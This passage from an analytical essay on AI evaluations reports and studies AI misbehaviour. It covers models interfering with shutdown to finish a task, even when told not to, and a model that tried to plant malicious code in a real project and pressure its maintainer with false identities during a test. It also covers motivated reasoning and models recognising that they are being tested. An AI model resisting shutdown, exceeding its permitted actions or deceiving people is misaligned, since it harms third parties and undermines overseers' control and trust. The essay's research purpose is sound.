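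This is evidence that memorisation still contributes to scores, and the difficulty of the "none" option can't explain it. But questions that a model can reconstruct may also be easier, for example because they describe common diseases in standard phrases. All twelve models showed the gap with multiple-choice options, but the same questions may be easy for all of them. Testing the models on reworded versions of both groups of questions would help distinguish memorisation from easier questions.

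### Models that resist shutdown

A similar dispute concerns why some models resist being shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, conducted for the research group Palisade. Each model had to solve a few simple mathematics problems and was warned partway through that its machine would soon shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. Some did so in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

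There are at least three possible explanations. The models might value their own survival, put finishing the task above the instruction, or be unsure which of two conflicting instructions has priority. A team at Google DeepMind tested these explanations by editing the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and running each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
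| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted any other action as non-compliance, even looking around before complying, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini resisted in 93 percent of runs. With no failures in 1,000 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below 0.3 percent, but only for this wording and this environment.

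The team then tried the same wording on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, partly to check that they hadn't tailored it to Gemini. Both models complied in all 500 runs of each version. A small replication by BlueDot used Palisade's measure, which counts only actual interference. In it, o4-mini interfered in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's original prompts, but never with prompts based on the clarified ones.

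The last two rows of the table are good evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted both when it learned that a newer model would replace it and when it had finished the task. Palisade's researchers agree, and say they never claimed the models had such a drive. Both sides attribute the behaviour largely to models trying to complete their task.

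Palisade and Google DeepMind disagree more about the role of unclear instructions. Palisade's researchers reply that this instruction didn't eliminate resistance in every model they tested. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found that they worked less well than its own. It concluded that small differences in wording matter a great deal, and that this environment therefore provides little evidence about whether models want to survive.

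That conclusion seems right, but it makes the ambiguity explanation difficult to test. If researchers can call an instruction ambiguous whenever a model fails to follow it, no result will count against the explanation. They would need to decide which instructions are clear before seeing how the models respond, perhaps by asking people which instruction has priority.

One of Schlatter and colleagues' results suggests that clarity isn't the only factor. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Moving an instruction doesn't make its wording less clear, though it may affect how much weight the model gives it.

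### How an instruction can hide a cause

Even if the clarified instruction had stopped the behaviour in every model, it might not have addressed the cause. Inserting "zx" stopped the small classifier's negative verdicts without addressing what caused them, and a strong instruction could likewise override almost any tendency in a model trained to follow instructions.

One critic of the Google DeepMind team's interpretation argues that a model may work out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but still give more weight to an explicit order. The critic sees this reasoning as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as continuing to run, are useful for almost any goal. On this view, the effect of the clarified instruction shows that the order outweighed the reasoning, but not that the reasoning was absent.

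A member of the team replies that the results can be explained by instruction following and reasoning about the current task alone. They don't rule out a more general tendency to avoid shutdown, but they aren't evidence for one. The critic thinks the distinction matters less than it seems, since a model that reaches the same conclusion separately in every task would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting preference. The team member is more optimistic because, if models reliably obey such rules, developers could add one to every task.

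The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well instructions will control more capable models. The edits don't settle this, because both explanations predict every result in the table. Shutting a model down after it has finished doesn't interfere with anything it is trying to do, so the critic would also expect the model to comply.

Keeping the instruction about priority while making the task more important could separate the explanations. If the instruction worked by removing confusion, the task's importance should make little difference. If the model weighs the task against the instruction, resistance should return as the task becomes more important. BlueDot suggests a similar test.

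The clarified prompt also combined several changes. It gave shutdown priority and told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which the team counted as non-compliance. Some of the increase from 84 to 100 percent may therefore have come from explaining what compliance meant. BlueDot's replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording of the questions together. Neither experiment shows which change was responsible.

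Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it may have taken the shutdown message as part of the challenge. This possibility appeared in its reasoning in a third of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, and in 89 percent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs in which it had been told to allow a shutdown. Telling the model that the shutdown wasn't part of the challenge, without changing the priorities, would test this explanation.

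### A replay in which telling the truth had no effect

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned actions in ten of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to its model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

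The model called the people it targeted "personas" in its reasoning, so it may have mistaken them for characters in the simulation. If so, accurate information should have stopped it. A rival explanation is that it would have continued anyway and used its statements about the simulation to justify this.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a study designed to separate these explanations, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the attempt to submit the malicious code and worked as follows:

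1. Have the model's history compressed into a summary, as normally happens when a long task no longer fits into the model's input.
2. Replace misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
3. Add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.
4. Let the model continue in a simulated environment with no internet access, and record whether it carries on with the attack.
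5. Separately, ask the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it is within the rules of the test.

The test used 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and outside the rules. But its attack rate didn't change, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every sample.

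### What a null result can show

When an edit has no effect, the edited fact may be irrelevant to the behaviour, the model may have ignored the edit, or the test may have been unable to detect a difference. Järviniemi and colleagues have evidence on the last two possibilities.

Adding clarifications changed the model's answers, so it could use the information at least when asked. With an added section that explicitly prohibited the attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 samples. Text in the summary can therefore influence what the model does, and the replay can detect a large effect. With the clarifications, the model attacked in all 25 samples, so we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate was at least 89 percent, which rules out a large decrease.

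This makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 continued merely because it lacked information about its target. A clarification could still have weakened the model's tendency to attack without reducing the number of attacks, since the model attacked in almost every run anyway. The researchers could look for such an effect at an earlier point, when the model was still choosing between approaches.

The experiment also started just before the attack, with a summary that still listed the attack's next steps, so the model received the plan together with facts that were reasons against it. It may have followed the list because it normally does so after its history is compressed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why Mythos 5 continued than about why it started.

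The same objection applies to the prohibition as to the clarified shutdown instruction. A prohibition can usually stop the attack, although it failed to in 3 of the 25 samples, but this does not show that the lack of a prohibition caused the attack.

The gap between models' answers and their actions also depended partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a gap in six of the seven models they compared. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, including Mythos 5.

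### Whether the model's reasoning was biased

Järviniemi and colleagues go further and suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion its task requires influences how it treats the evidence. All 15 invalid arguments they listed from models about the maintainer supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although human programmers often use such assistants.

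This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was simulated were more likely to be invalid, and so to end up on the list, than arguments for the right conclusion. A matched experiment would use a simulated maintainer and make the attack useless for the task. The model's errors should then still favour the conclusion that the maintainer is simulated if it just tends to mistake things for simulations, but not if it reasons towards whatever helps it.

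Another of their results supports the hypothesis better. As Mythos 5 continued with the attack, it stated more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, which saw only the actions and their results, judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one. Mythos 5's statements therefore moved against most of the evidence. However, the experiment was a simulation, and Mythos 5 considered whether its results were simulated in 9 percent of runs.

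Suspicion of this kind also makes models hard to compare. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did. But newer Anthropic models were more likely to reason that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

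### Matched edits and advance predictions

*MemoReason* (2026) shows how a control edit can help identify the cause of a change in behaviour. It replaces the names and other details in a document with fictitious ones and asks models questions about the edited document. The replacement changes the correct answer to some questions but not others. Both kinds of question involve unfamiliar details, but a remembered answer conflicts with the document only when the correct answer has changed.

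When the correct answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse. When it stayed the same, only three did, with results ranging from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5. This suggests that unfamiliar details alone don't explain the falls. However, counting significant results isn't the same as testing whether one fall is larger than the other. That requires a direct comparison:

effect of interest = change after the main edit − change after the control edit

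If accuracy falls by 30 points after the main edit and by 10 after the control, the difference is 20 points. This calculation assumes that the control has all the side effects of the main edit and that the effects add up. The two groups of questions should also be similar. For example, a group with more arithmetic might be more sensitive to any change. Niven and Kao's negated claims came closer to this ideal, because each new question was almost the same as the original but had the opposite answer.

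Researchers also need to say in advance which edits they will try. Palisade's researchers point out that there are so many possible prompts that a long enough search can find one that removes almost any behaviour. A wording found by searching therefore needs a fresh test, as with the prompt counterfactuals. The Google DeepMind team ran such a test when it tried its wording on two further models.

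For the AISI replay, one could write four summaries of equal length. Two would describe the maintainer as real and two as part of the simulation. Only one summary in each pair would list the attack among the next steps. If a mistaken belief causes the behaviour, the attack rate should depend on whether the summary describes the maintainer as real or simulated. If the model is following its earlier plan, the rate should depend on whether the attack is listed. If the model will use any route that might complete the task, the rate should be high for all four summaries.
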